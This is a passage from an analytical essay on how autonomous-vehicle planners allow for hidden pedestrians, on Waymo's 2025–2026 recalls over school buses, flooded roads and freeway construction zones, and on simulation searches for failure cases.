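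*Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) describes a way to account for pedestrians the car cannot see. Wherever the edge of the car's view crosses a place where people may walk, the software adds a phantom pedestrian, who could be anywhere along that stretch of the edge, facing any direction and moving at up to 2 metres per second. The software then predicts the area the phantom could reach, as it would for a real pedestrian, and the planner has to keep the car out of that area.

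Where phantom pedestrians can appear therefore depends on the map. Pavements and crossings always count as places where people may walk, but users decide whether to include other areas, such as parking areas. If the map left out the gaps between parked cars, no phantom child would appear there. *Occlusion-aware Risk Assessment and Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) avoids this by letting phantom pedestrians appear anywhere, on the grounds that people who break the rules can go everywhere that people who follow them can.

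The planner also needs a fallback for when it can't find a safe way forward. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer, 2018) describes one for hidden vehicles. Ten times a second, its planner takes the next short piece of the intended path and adds a full stop at the end. The car drives that piece only if no hidden vehicle could get in the way of either part. Otherwise it makes the stop that the planner verified a tenth of a second earlier. If the car starts in a safe state and the method's assumptions hold, it always has a safe stop available.

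A planner that accounts for hidden vehicles was tested at three simulated junctions with perfect sensors. At one of them, a container blocked the view of a main road. A planner that ignored hidden vehicles kept its speed for 2.1 seconds and then could not avoid a collision unless the other driver reacted. The new planner slowed the car and stopped it in time. If no other vehicle had been coming, it could have merged after slowing to about 5 mph at the point where it could see far enough.

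Koschi and Althoff added pedestrians to the method and took it onto real roads, but they did not test how it handles hidden children. In a parking lot in 2018, their car was driving at 2 metres per second when it stopped automatically for a visible pedestrian. In 2019 they ran the prediction software on public roads around Munich, on four drives along a 17-kilometre route. The software made 211,863 predictions for phantom road users and was fast enough, taking about 10 milliseconds per planning cycle. But the field of view was a simple rectangle without occlusions, so the phantoms appeared at its edges and not behind parked cars. They also planned the car's paths after the drives, because they did not yet have permission to let the planner control the car.

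### Who decides how fast a child can run

Such a guarantee covers only people who move as the model assumes. Koschi and Althoff's limit of 2 metres per second is roughly the speed at which walking turns into running, so the guarantee doesn't cover hidden children who run. They cite ISO 13855, a standard for protecting people from dangerous machinery, as one source for their speed limits. On the Munich drives, the software had to raise the limit in 5.8% of its predictions for detected pedestrians, to an average of 3.39 metres per second. Koschi and Althoff attribute most violations of their assumptions to measurement error or gaps in the map, but some people did exceed the limits.

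Other researchers have assumed even lower speeds. *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023) simulates a pedestrian who steps out from between two parked cars. By the time the sensors detected the pedestrian 6.5 metres away, the planner had cut the car's speed by 65%. But the planner assumed that pedestrians move no faster than 0.84 metres per second, and the simulated pedestrian walked at exactly that speed. A running child could move almost five times as fast.

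*Safe, Deterministic Trajectory Planning for Unstructured and Partially Occluded Environments* (2021) shows how much a path's safety rating depends on the assumed speed of pedestrians. Looking two seconds ahead, it rated the same path through a garage "safe" for pedestrians who move at up to 0.5 metres per second, "critical" at 1.5 and "hazardous" at 2.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye proposed in 2017, uses assumptions like these to assign blame. Its best-known formula gives the distance a car must keep from the vehicle in front:

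d = vρ + ½αρ² + (v + αρ)²/2β − f²/2γ.

Here v is the car's speed, ρ its response time and f the speed of the vehicle in front. The formula assumes that the car accelerates at no more than α while it is responding and then brakes at β or harder, and that the vehicle in front brakes no harder than γ. With a stationary obstacle (f = 0) and no acceleration (α = 0), the formula reduces to the stopping distance, vρ + v²/2β.

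Under RSS, a car that keeps its distance and makes the "proper response" to danger is not to blame for a collision. The car must also be cautious where visibility is limited, but how cautious depends on how fast a hidden person is assumed to move. If a child runs faster than that, the car can follow every rule in the model and still hit her. Koschi and Althoff acknowledge that absolute safety is impossible and aim for "legal safety", meaning that the car does not cause accidents.

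IEEE 2846, a standard issued by the engineering association IEEE in 2022, lists the kinds of assumption that a safety model should make about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of others, such as their highest speed and acceleration, but does not set the numbers. A developer who assumes a top pedestrian speed of 2 metres per second and one who assumes 4 could therefore both follow the standard. In the table above, with two metres of clearance, the first developer's vehicle would pass a parked van at up to 22 mph and the second's at up to 6 mph.

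The developer is the first to decide what is foreseeable, partly through its choice of tests. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo adapted its tests when it expanded beyond Chandler, Arizona. Map data showed 34% more street parking in San Francisco and Phoenix, and double parking was also more common there. Waymo already ran tests in which pedestrians emerged from behind parked vehicles. It added more tests with double-parked vehicles, including one in which someone jumps from the back of a delivery truck into the car's path.

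Regulators and courts may disagree with a developer's choice, often after a collision, as NHTSA's questions about "appropriate caution" in Santa Monica suggest. It would be better to agree beforehand on the running speed a planner must assume. A running child outside a school is foreseeable in any ordinary sense, and researchers could measure how fast children of different ages run there. A regulator could then require planners to allow for, say, the speed that 95% of those children do not exceed.

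### Planning with probabilities

Worst-case methods treat a possible child the same way no matter how likely she is to be there. *I Know You Can't See Me* (2021) notes that developers have to tune such methods so the car does not disrupt traffic. Probabilistic methods avoid this problem, but they can't offer the same guarantees.

Many of them use the partially observable Markov decision processes introduced earlier. The planner in *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (2018) starts with a probability for each possible state of the crosswalk and chooses the action with the best expected result. After each action, it updates the probabilities based on what the sensors detect and chooses again.

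Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance (an invented figure) that a child is hidden behind a van. As the car moves forward, its sensors cover half the hidden area and detect no one. If a child was equally likely to be in either half, the chance that one is still hidden falls to about 1 in 2,000, and the planner can let the car go a little faster. If the sensors instead detect a small moving shape, the probability of a child rises sharply and the car slows.

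Planners usually can't evaluate every possible future in time, so they examine a random sample. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) points out that this handles rare events poorly, and dangerous cases are rare. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a child appears and the planner samples 100 futures, there is about a 90% chance that none of them includes a child. The planner would then choose a speed as if no child could appear, unless its developers made it sample dangerous cases more often.

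Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, set an upper limit on the risk. They simulate many trips from a given position and speed. In each trip the car drives normally until a pedestrian comes into view and then brakes hard, and the share of trips without a collision estimates the probability of staying safe. The controller has to keep this probability, Ψ, above 1 − ε, where ε is the risk that the designer will tolerate. In its simplest form, the rule is

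expected rate of change of Ψ ≥ −η(Ψ − (1 − ε)),

where η is a constant between 0 and 1. While the car is safer than the target, the probability may fall, but ever more slowly as it gets close. If it drops below the target, the car has to act to raise it.

Wang and colleagues allow some risk because a car allowed none could be unable to move until it had seen the whole hidden area. For example, no speed rules out contact with the child a metre from the car's path. Their method makes the accepted risk explicit, but the figure is only as good as the simulated pedestrians it is based on. Somebody also has to choose ε, and that choice is harder to defend in public than a speed limit.

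### Learning where people emerge

A probabilistic planner needs the probability that someone is hidden in a particular place. *Pedestrian Emergence Estimation and Occlusion-Aware Risk Assessment for Urban Autonomous Driving* (2021) uses what the car can see, including parked cars and people on the pavement, to estimate where pedestrians will emerge. Its simulated test street had parked cars on both sides, and some of the visible pedestrians never crossed. Including pedestrians who don't cross makes the test more realistic, because a planner that predicted everyone would cross would slow down constantly.

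Other systems learn from recorded traffic to infer hidden road users. For example, if two cars brake for no visible reason, someone may be crossing in front of them. Such systems often predict the same hidden person several times. Suppose the chance that a child will run out is 1 in 25,000, which is too low for the planner in the earlier example to slow. If the system reports the child three times and the planner adds the chances, the total is about 1 in 8,300, and the car brakes. *Don't double it* (Rothenhäusler, Mazzola and colleagues, 2026) presents MatchInformer, a system that uses a matching step to reduce such duplicates.

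### What recent tests measured

*OnCue* (2026) generates simulated scenarios in which a vehicle or other object hides a road user until late. One of the planners it tests is built on the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following the vehicle ahead. In 53 tests of anticipation with pedestrians, this planner collided every time when the pedestrian was hidden, but only 12 times (22.6%) when nothing blocked the view. In 43 similar tests with cyclists, it collided every time with the view blocked and 34.9% of the time without. *OnCue* builds its scenarios to be dangerous, so these are not collision rates for ordinary streets. They do show that a planner that avoids most of these pedestrians when they are visible can still hit all of them when they are hidden.

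Nyberg and colleagues compared three versions of one planner in a simulation of a car approaching the crest of a hill. The car's target speed was 15 metres per second (34 mph), and its view ahead shrank from 50 metres to 15. In one variant of the scenario, a stationary vehicle stood just beyond the crest.

The version that ignored hidden vehicles kept its speed and could not stop in time. The second version had a safety filter, software that overrides the planner when a hidden vehicle could make a collision unavoidable. The filter did not intervene for two seconds, then braked as hard as it could, whether or not there was anything behind the crest. When there was nothing, the car sped up sharply until the filter intervened again. The third version accounted for what the car would be able to see later. It slowed early and smoothly, and could still stop for the hidden vehicle.

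With the researchers' braking rate of 5 metres per second squared and delay of 0.2 seconds, the stopping formula gives a limit of about 25 mph at the crest. Both cautious versions had to keep roughly to that limit, but one slowed earlier, which a passenger and the driver behind would much prefer. The test covered only one hill and one type of hidden object, and the researchers reported neither collision rates nor the time lost.

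There is even less evidence from real roads. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports experiments at junctions with blocked views, in simulation and with a real vehicle. It assumes that hidden vehicles stay in their lanes, and it leaves pedestrians to future work because their movements are harder to bound. Wang and colleagues modelled hidden pedestrians but tested their controller only in the CARLA driving simulator. None of this work establishes how many children such a planner would save on real streets or how much it would lengthen journeys.

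Developers can also build early slowing into training examples. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a rule-based expert that drives past places where a pedestrian may emerge. It slows to a safe speed, takes 0.5 seconds to react when someone appears, and brakes at up to 8 metres per second squared. Each scene has a paired control, and the expert drives identically in both until the pedestrian appears. This pairing is sensible because a model should learn to slow for the blind spot before it knows whether anyone is there. One in five of the pedestrians is a child, but the highest walking speed listed is 2.8 metres per second, so a sprinting child would be faster than any pedestrian in the examples.

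### Caution beside every parked car

The main objection to this approach is that a car which allows for a running child behind every parked vehicle will hardly move. That is true of the strictest version. On a 500-metre street lined with parked cars, driving at 6 mph instead of 25 adds more than two minutes. Even 6 mph would be too fast wherever the car had to pass within a metre of a gap between parked cars.

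A planner can recover some of that time by storing what the sensors have already detected. In Orzechowski and colleagues' third simulation, a passing vehicle blocked the view of a lane that had been partly visible a moment before. Their planner did not retain the earlier view and slowed more than necessary. *Reasoning about Potential Hidden Traffic Participants by Tracking* keeps such observations and uses them to rule out places where someone could be hidden. For example, if a gap between two vans was empty one second ago, a person walking at 1.4 metres per second can be at most 1.4 metres inside it. This helps less with children, who can run 4 metres in that second. The planner can also wrongly rule out a child who climbs out of one of the vehicles, as the girl in Santa Monica did.

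Using context to decide when to slow could save much more time, because most parked cars have no child behind them and a good driver can often tell which ones might. Suppose the chance of a preventable collision with a hidden child is 1 in 50,000 for an average parked van. With the earlier penalties, the car slows only when the chance exceeds 1 in 10,000, so it keeps its speed. If the chance is twenty times higher outside a primary school at home time, or 1 in 2,500, the car slows. Slowing to 6 mph for 50 metres outside the school adds about 13 seconds to the trip, which passengers would presumably accept.

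A ball is much stronger evidence. Suppose a ball rolls out ahead of one in ten children who run into the road, but appears only once in 100,000 times when no child is coming. Seeing a ball then multiplies the odds that a child is coming by 10,000, which raises the probability for the average van from 1 in 50,000 to about 1 in 6. The planner should brake at once when it sees a ball, but need not brake beside the thousands of vans where none appears.

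A low-mounted sensor may detect the shoes of a child hidden behind a van. If the sensors would detect her feet nine times in ten, seeing no feet cuts the chance of a hidden child outside the school from 1 in 2,500 to about 1 in 25,000, and the car can keep its speed. If they would detect them only half the time, the chance falls only to about 1 in 5,000, and the car should still slow. Wheels and kerbs block the view under a van, and small shoes are hard to detect, so developers would have to measure how often the sensors miss a child's feet before letting the car go faster when it sees none.

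Some published methods could use this sort of knowledge. Koschi and colleagues suggest that, when a child is playing beside the road, a program that predicts people's intentions could switch off the assumption that pedestrians obey the rules. Wang and colleagues' model of a pedestrian's decisions can include physical and social surroundings. Developers would still have to supply the facts about schools, hours and balls, although driving models trained on language may already contain some of them.

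A planner could also vary its worst case with context. It might allow for a hidden child running at 4 metres per second near schools and playgrounds, and for someone walking at 1.4 metres per second elsewhere. With two metres of clearance, the car would be limited to 6 mph near schools and playgrounds and 35 mph elsewhere, where the ordinary speed limit would usually be lower anyway. This would remove most of the delay. But children also run out on quiet streets with no school, no ball and no visible feet, where the planner would be allowing only for someone walking.

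## Waymo's recalls of 2025 and 2026: school buses, floods and construction zones

In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis began to break a US traffic rule about stopped school buses. While a bus flashes its red lights and holds out its stop arm, a hinged sign on its side, traffic generally has to stop and stay stopped, even if no child is in sight. A car can follow this rule without predicting anything about children, such as whether one is hidden behind the bus.

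### How an update made stopped cars drive on

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed on 10 December. Its cars already had features to keep them from holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released an update that changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. Cars with this update would slow or stop for a school bus, judge that they were in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on while the red lights were still flashing.

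This was a regression. According to Waymo, the features already existed, but the cars had not behaved this way until the August release. The company has not published how its planner weighs competing aims, but an invented example shows how a change in prediction could have this effect. In it, the planner assigns a penalty of 10 to blocking a priority vehicle and 4 to passing a stopped school bus. The old prediction software estimates a 1 in 10 chance that the bus is trying to move, so waiting has an expected penalty of 1, which is less than 4, and the car waits. The new software raises that chance to 1 in 2, so the expected penalty for waiting rises to 5 and the car passes the bus.

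In this example, the penalty for passing the bus was always far too low. Under the old release, the mistake didn't affect how the cars drove, so their driving would not have revealed it. It was a dormant weakness of the kind ISO 21448 describes, but here the developer's own update activated it.

Waymo deployed the release broadly only in mid-September, so fewer cars used it for several weeks. But a small rollout is a poor way to find a rare failure. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. The fleet was driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), so there was roughly one citation for every 1.2 million miles. A trial group driving a twentieth of the fleet's weekly miles would have needed about twelve weeks to receive one citation. The fault was probably more common than the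 citations suggest, because many violations never lead to one. Even so, testing the new release with a simulated school bus would have been much quicker, provided that the simulation also led the software to infer that the bus driver wanted to move.

Waymo told the regulator that no collisions had resulted and that the sensors for detecting pedestrians kept working while the cars drove past the buses. The working sensors are some reassurance, since a car would presumably have braked for a child in view. But a school bus blocks the sensors' view, so they can't detect a child who is about to come round the front of it.

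### Violations after the fix

In the first known event, on 22 September, a Waymo slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo detected this through its own monitoring. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo stopped at a side street beside a school bus, then drove around the front of the bus and down its other side, close to students who were getting off. NHTSA learned of the Atlanta incident from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. The two accounts may describe the same event, although the car slowed in one and stopped in the other.

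In October, Waymo's engineers found why such events had become more frequent. On 30 October the company decided to send out a hotfix, a patch outside the normal release schedule, and it updated the cars in stages from 5 to 17 November. The hotfix was meant to stop the software from putting getting out of another vehicle's way ahead of staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on.

In Austin, Texas, the school district could check for itself whether the fix worked. It had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. On 20 November, the district's lawyers reported 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week, in a letter to Waymo, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). In one, a student had just crossed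 in front of the Waymo and was still in the road when it drove on. Five of the 19 happened after 5 November, when, according to the letter, Waymo assured the district that updates were in place.

Those five violations don't necessarily show that the hotfix failed. Waymo began installing it on 5 November and didn't reach every car until 17 November, so some or all of the five may have involved cars with the old software. If so, Waymo gave the district its assurance too early, which is a serious mistake when people are deciding whether children are safe.

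The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Four days later Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked whether Waymo had complied and whether it planned a recall (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo agreed to a recall but would not suspend service (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, claimed that the November updates had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025).

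In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses from different manufacturers and a parking lot. Waymo brought two cars, and the tests lasted four hours. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed the tests. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* describes a video from 19 December in which a Waymo slows but doesn't fully stop as an adult and a child cross in front of it on their way to a bus. By then the cameras had recorded at least 22 violations, and children were visible in seven of them. The count reached 24 by mid-January.

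Waymo described the December session as collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions", which suggests its engineers suspected a second problem with recognizing whether a bus's signals are on. The November hotfix changed what a car does once it knows it has to wait for a bus, so it would not help a car that misreads the lights. The session was a sensible way to study this, but it would have been more useful before Waymo told the district and the regulator that the problem was solved.

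It is unclear from the Austin numbers how much the hotfix helped. The count rose by five in the eight weeks after the district's letter. At the earlier rate of 1.5 violations a week, it would have risen by 12, but the schools were closed for some of that time. If holidays took up three of the eight weeks, the earlier rate would have produced seven or eight violations on average, with about a one-in-four chance of five or fewer.

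### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin. It turned on its red lights and extended its two stop arms while students got on. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no median. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary page, describes what happened next.

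An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane next to it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, another car passed on its right. A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. The car behind followed it. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody was hurt.

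The August regression alone doesn't explain this incident. The car stopped and, as designed, referred a question it couldn't resolve to a human assistant, who answered incorrectly. The NTSB has not explained why. The assistant may have had a poor view, misunderstood the question, or taken the passing cars as a sign that traffic was free to move.

Waymo could have designed the car to give the answer less weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car's software estimates a 90% chance that the signals are on, and that assistants answer this question wrongly one time in fifty. After a "No", the chance that the signals are on is still about 1 in 6. A car that simply obeys the answer ignores that chance. Waiting would take perhaps a minute, while driving on could kill a child, so the car should stay where it is or ask again. Asking a second assistant would help only if that person had a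 better view, because two people looking at the same unclear picture are likely to make the same mistake.

Almost six weeks earlier, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), dated 3 December, NHTSA had asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around school buses, the criteria for letting a car proceed, and how the company designs and changes the remote assistants' interface. Remote assistance can cover a gap in the software, but the assistants' errors then become part of the system's error rate, so developers need to test the assistants' answers as they would test a detector.

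The incident also complicates the comparison with people, because until the Waymo got its answer, it drove more cautiously than the other vehicles that passed the bus. There were five of these, presumably with human drivers, and four of them passed while the Waymo was waiting or just after it had stopped.

### Counting violations without counting buses

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006) covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a recall had fixed the defect. Reuters reported that, according to the agency, most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the remedy. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

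NHTSA's finding is worrying, but even a fairly successful repair could produce it. Only eight weeks passed between the first known event and the end of the rollout. Suppose two incidents a week occurred in that period, 16 in total, and the repair then cut the rate to one every two weeks. The next forty weeks of school would bring 20 more, so most incidents would come after the repair even though it had cut the rate by three-quarters. Growth in the fleet and closer attention from districts and journalists would also raise the later count.

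Waymo's reply is also inconclusive. A car can pass a bus illegally without being cited, because a citation requires a camera or a witness and someone who decides to issue it. The months since March also include the summer holidays. If accurate, the claim still deserves some weight, because Austin's buses all have cameras and the district had been recording several violations a month. Many weeks of term without a citation there would be hard to explain by luck, though they could mean that Waymo had started keeping its cars away from the buses.

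Comparing the rate of violations per encounter with a stopped school bus before and after the fix would settle the matter. NHTSA asked Waymo in December for the number of encounters each car had had. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026), a post on a little-known blog that cites the agency's filing, reports that NHTSA has kept even the total number of incidents confidential. The best public figure on encounters comes from Peña, quoted in Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026), who says Waymo's cars safely navigate "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". If that means 2,000 a week, one violation a week would be a rate of 1 in 2,000. But Peña doesn't say what counts as an encounter. If the figure includes buses that are moving or parked with their lights off, the rate for buses that are loading children would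 be much higher.

Checking Waymo's claim to be better than human drivers requires the same figures for people. Austin's cameras now catch a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, but that total can't be compared directly with Waymo's 24 because Waymos are a tiny part of the city's traffic. The total used to be 10,000 to 12,000, and Hafezizadeh credits part of the fall to fewer repeat offenders. Human drivers seem to learn something from being ticketed, which a fixed system can't do.

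Blad also reports that Atlanta's schools have recorded nine violations by Waymos since May 2025, more than three months before the August release. If any happened before that release reached the city, the regression can't be the only cause, and fixing it could not have solved the whole problem.

### Flooded roads

The flood recall involved a different kind of failure. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to drive through but continued at reduced speed, according to another report Waymo filed with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

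The software detected the flooding but responded wrongly. Slowing down suits a large puddle, and it is the usual advice when it is unclear what lies ahead, but a car that enters deep water slowly can still lose control. A cautious default therefore has to match the hazard. Slowing to 15 mph may be adequate for an unknown object beside the road, but no speed is safe for entering a flood of unknown depth. Stopping on a fast road is also dangerous because the driver behind may not expect it, which might be why the software slowed the car instead of stopping it.

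On the same day, before new software was ready, Waymo used weather controls on the service and changes to the cars' maps to narrow the operational design domain, excluding times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. Four days later its Safety Board decided on a recall of 3,791 vehicles, which described these restrictions as an interim remedy.

This restriction took hours to put in place, whereas the school-bus hotfix had taken weeks. It can't introduce a regression into the driving software because it doesn't change that software, and it works without a complete diagnosis. But the cars still can't handle a flood if they meet one. Waymo had not filed a final remedy by 11 May, when NHTSA's letter *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) required it to file an amended report describing one.

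The restriction also relies on predicting where the water will be. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Those streets may have been slower ones that the April restrictions did not cover, or the weather controls may have missed them. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, by the safety engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen, argues that a car can still meet a condition excluded from its domain, so it needs an acceptable response. For a flood, that means recognizing the water and stopping before reaching it, which the car on 20 April failed to do.

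Restricting service suits floods because they are rare and forecasters can often give some warning. Children are on most streets every day, but a developer can still restrict service when and where they are most exposed, as Austin's schools asked. Their request was large, covering more than eight hours of every school day, including both rush hours. A narrower restriction could have kept the cars off bus routes when buses were due, which the district knows in advance. Waymo accepted a restriction for floods within hours but refused one for school buses while violations continued. Its confidence in the November hotfix may explain the difference, but the violations in December and January suggest that this confidence was premature.

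### Freeway construction zones

In November 2025, Waymo began offering freeway rides in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign and into a planned construction zone, and five similar events followed on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operation dealt with closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June.

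The amended version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed on 2 July, gives two reasons for these events. Sometimes the software did not recognize the construction zone. At other times it gave too much weight to other freeway hazards and entered the zone to avoid them. The second fault resembles the one with the school buses, because in both cases the software prioritized a sensible aim, such as getting out of a bus's way, over something more important.

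Elliot Slade told CBS News that he and his fiancée were riding in a Waymo in May when it drove through a construction zone with signs, lights and police ahead, and that it sped up. He said police chased the car, which left the freeway and pulled into a residential neighbourhood.

Waymo described the remedy only in general terms in the first version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), dated 17 June, and gave more detail in the July version. The new software is better at recognizing freeway construction zones and ranks them higher relative to other hazards. It also slows the car when it detects that it *may* be in one. This is the most promising of the changes because the software doesn't have to be certain that it has recognized a zone. Outside the software, Waymo improved its handling of planned closures and made more remote assistance available to cars that enter a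 zone. It began installing the update on 16 June, returned to freeways from 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

Despite the repair, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on 5 November. The next day, a Waymo on another freeway tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which officers slow all the traffic behind them. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). Waymo halted commercial freeway rides in all its markets and said the construction-zone encounters had caused no injuries or collisions.

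The three cars that entered one closure presumably had the same software, so this was more like one repeated failure than three separate ones. Shared software makes such gaps easier to find because they soon recur, but several cars may drive towards the same road workers before anyone can intervene.

As with the school buses, it is unclear how far the June repair reduced the problem. Waymo's cars drove on freeways for about 19 weeks before the November events, and the company expanded during that time, adding freeway rides in Austin in September. The rate per mile may have fallen a good deal, but the cars again entered a closed part of Route 101 where people and machines were working, the behaviour Waymo had recalled them for. Neither the company nor the DMV has explained publicly whether the software failed to recognize the closure or gave priority to something else.

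The traffic break may have exposed a different gap. Waymo's recall software included a better response to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone. If the car on 6 November did not detect this, the improvement would not have applied. An engineer working from the broader rule that nobody should pass a police car holding back traffic might have covered both situations.

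In June, Waymo resumed freeway driving nine days after it began to install its update. This time, it must show the DMV that its corrections work before its driverless cars can return to California's freeways. Meanwhile, it can test on freeways outside the state with human drivers on board, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). This outside check should make it harder to lift a restriction too soon, though much depends on what evidence the DMV accepts.

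### Where the repairs broke down

When Waymo's own monitoring or an outside complaint reveals a failure, engineers look for the cause, and the company may restrict where the cars drive while it writes a patch. It then validates the patch, installs it and watches for the failure to return. Waymo went through these steps at very different speeds in the three recalls.

| | School buses | Flooded roads | Construction zones |
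|---|---|---|---|
| First known event | 22 September 2025 | 20 April 2026 | 11 April 2026 |
| First restriction | None | Same day | 9 days later or more |
| New software on every car | After 56 days | Not by 11 May 2026 | After 79 days |
| Further failures reported | December 2025 | May 2026 | November 2026 |

Monitoring was not the weakest step, since Waymo noticed the first school-bus event itself and noticed in October that such events were becoming more common. But its cars were passing the buses because the software classified this as correct, so they were unlikely to flag the events as errors. Austin's cameras counted the events independently of Waymo's software and continued after Waymo believed it had solved the problem, which is the main reason the public knows that it hadn't. Few hazards are recorded independently in this way. For example, no camera records every time a driverless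 car passes a queue outside a school too fast and no child runs out.

In the school bus case, the problem was diagnosis and validation. Waymo found and fixed a real cause, then treated the wider problem as solved. Its report to NHTSA refers to "successful validation" of the hotfix but does not describe the tests. If the tests checked only that a car no longer moved off to clear a bus's path, the hotfix could have passed them while the cars still misread the lights. A better test would have had cars running the new release approach many stopped buses, with different lights, in different weather and from every direction, and counted every illegal pass, whatever its cause.

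In the flood case, Waymo quickly restricted its cars but stalled before finishing the software fix. A restriction that works makes that fix less urgent. In the construction zone case, Waymo carried out every step, including two rounds of restriction, and the failure still recurred. The weak point was probably validation again, since the update could handle the closures Waymo had tested it on and still fail at a different arrangement of cones.

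The school-bus regression complicates the idea that developers can always extend a system to cover what it missed, because the work of checking a release grows faster than the list of things the system can do. A planner that balances twenty aims has 190 pairs that might conflict, and each new aim can conflict with every existing one. A change to prediction can upset the balance between any of them.

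The earlier calculation in which every release halved the remaining risk left out regressions. Suppose each release removes a share r of the existing risk R but also adds a new risk δ. After the release, the risk is

(1 − r)R + δ.

If each release removes a fraction r of the existing risk and adds new risk δ, the risk eventually settles at δ/r. For example, if every release halves the existing risk but adds new faults worth 5% of the original, the risk will level off at about 10% of the original. To get below that, developers have to add fewer faults with each release or remove old ones faster. Both depend on finding failures before a release reaches the road, because a new fault may not appear until after a million miles of driving, and every car in the fleet has it in the meantime.

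## Searching for gaps in simulation before they appear on the road

Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses for weeks before the company found out why. Finding such faults in simulation is safer, because the software drives through computer-generated traffic and a collision hurts nobody. But most simulated traffic is as uneventful as real traffic, so a developer who just lets the simulated cars drive will wait a long time for a failure. Researchers have therefore developed ways to direct simulations towards situations where the software is likely to fail.

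### Varying a known scenario

The simplest method starts from a scenario that developers already know, such as a child running out from behind a van. They list what can vary, including where she starts, how fast she runs and when she emerges, and look for the values at which the car fails. Trying every combination of 40 values for each of three parameters takes 64,000 runs, and a fourth parameter would multiply that by 40. A search that uses each result to choose the next trial needs far fewer runs.

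Suppose a car passes the van at 8 metres per second (18 mph), takes 0.3 seconds to respond and brakes at 7 metres per second squared. The child, running at 4 metres per second, needs half a second to reach the car's path and another half second to cross it. The search varies only how far the car is from her line of travel when she comes into view.

| Trial | Car's distance when she emerges | Result | Choice of the next trial |
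|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 m | Car is 13.7 m away when she clears its path | Try a shorter distance |
| 2 | 12 m | Car is 5.7 m away when she clears its path | The gap shrinks by a metre per metre and would reach zero at 6.3 m, so try just below that |
| 3 | 6 m | Car hits her at 8 mph | Look for a harder impact at a shorter distance |
| 4 | 5 m | Car hits her at 12 mph | The impact is getting worse, so go shorter still |
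| 5 | 3 m | Front of the car passes before she arrives | Too short, so try between 3 and 5 m |
| 6 | 4 m | Car hits her at 14 mph | Try between 3 and 4 m |
| 7 | 3.5 m | Front of the car passes before she arrives | Stop, as the worst case lies between 3.5 and 4 m |

Testing every half metre up to 20 metres would have taken 40 runs. A developer who tested only at 10 and 20 metres would have found nothing wrong.

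The child's speed matters just as much. A child walking at 1.4 metres per second takes 1.4 seconds to reach the car's path. By then, either the car has nearly stopped short of her or its front has already passed. A developer who simulated only walking children would never see the front of the car hit one, at any distance.

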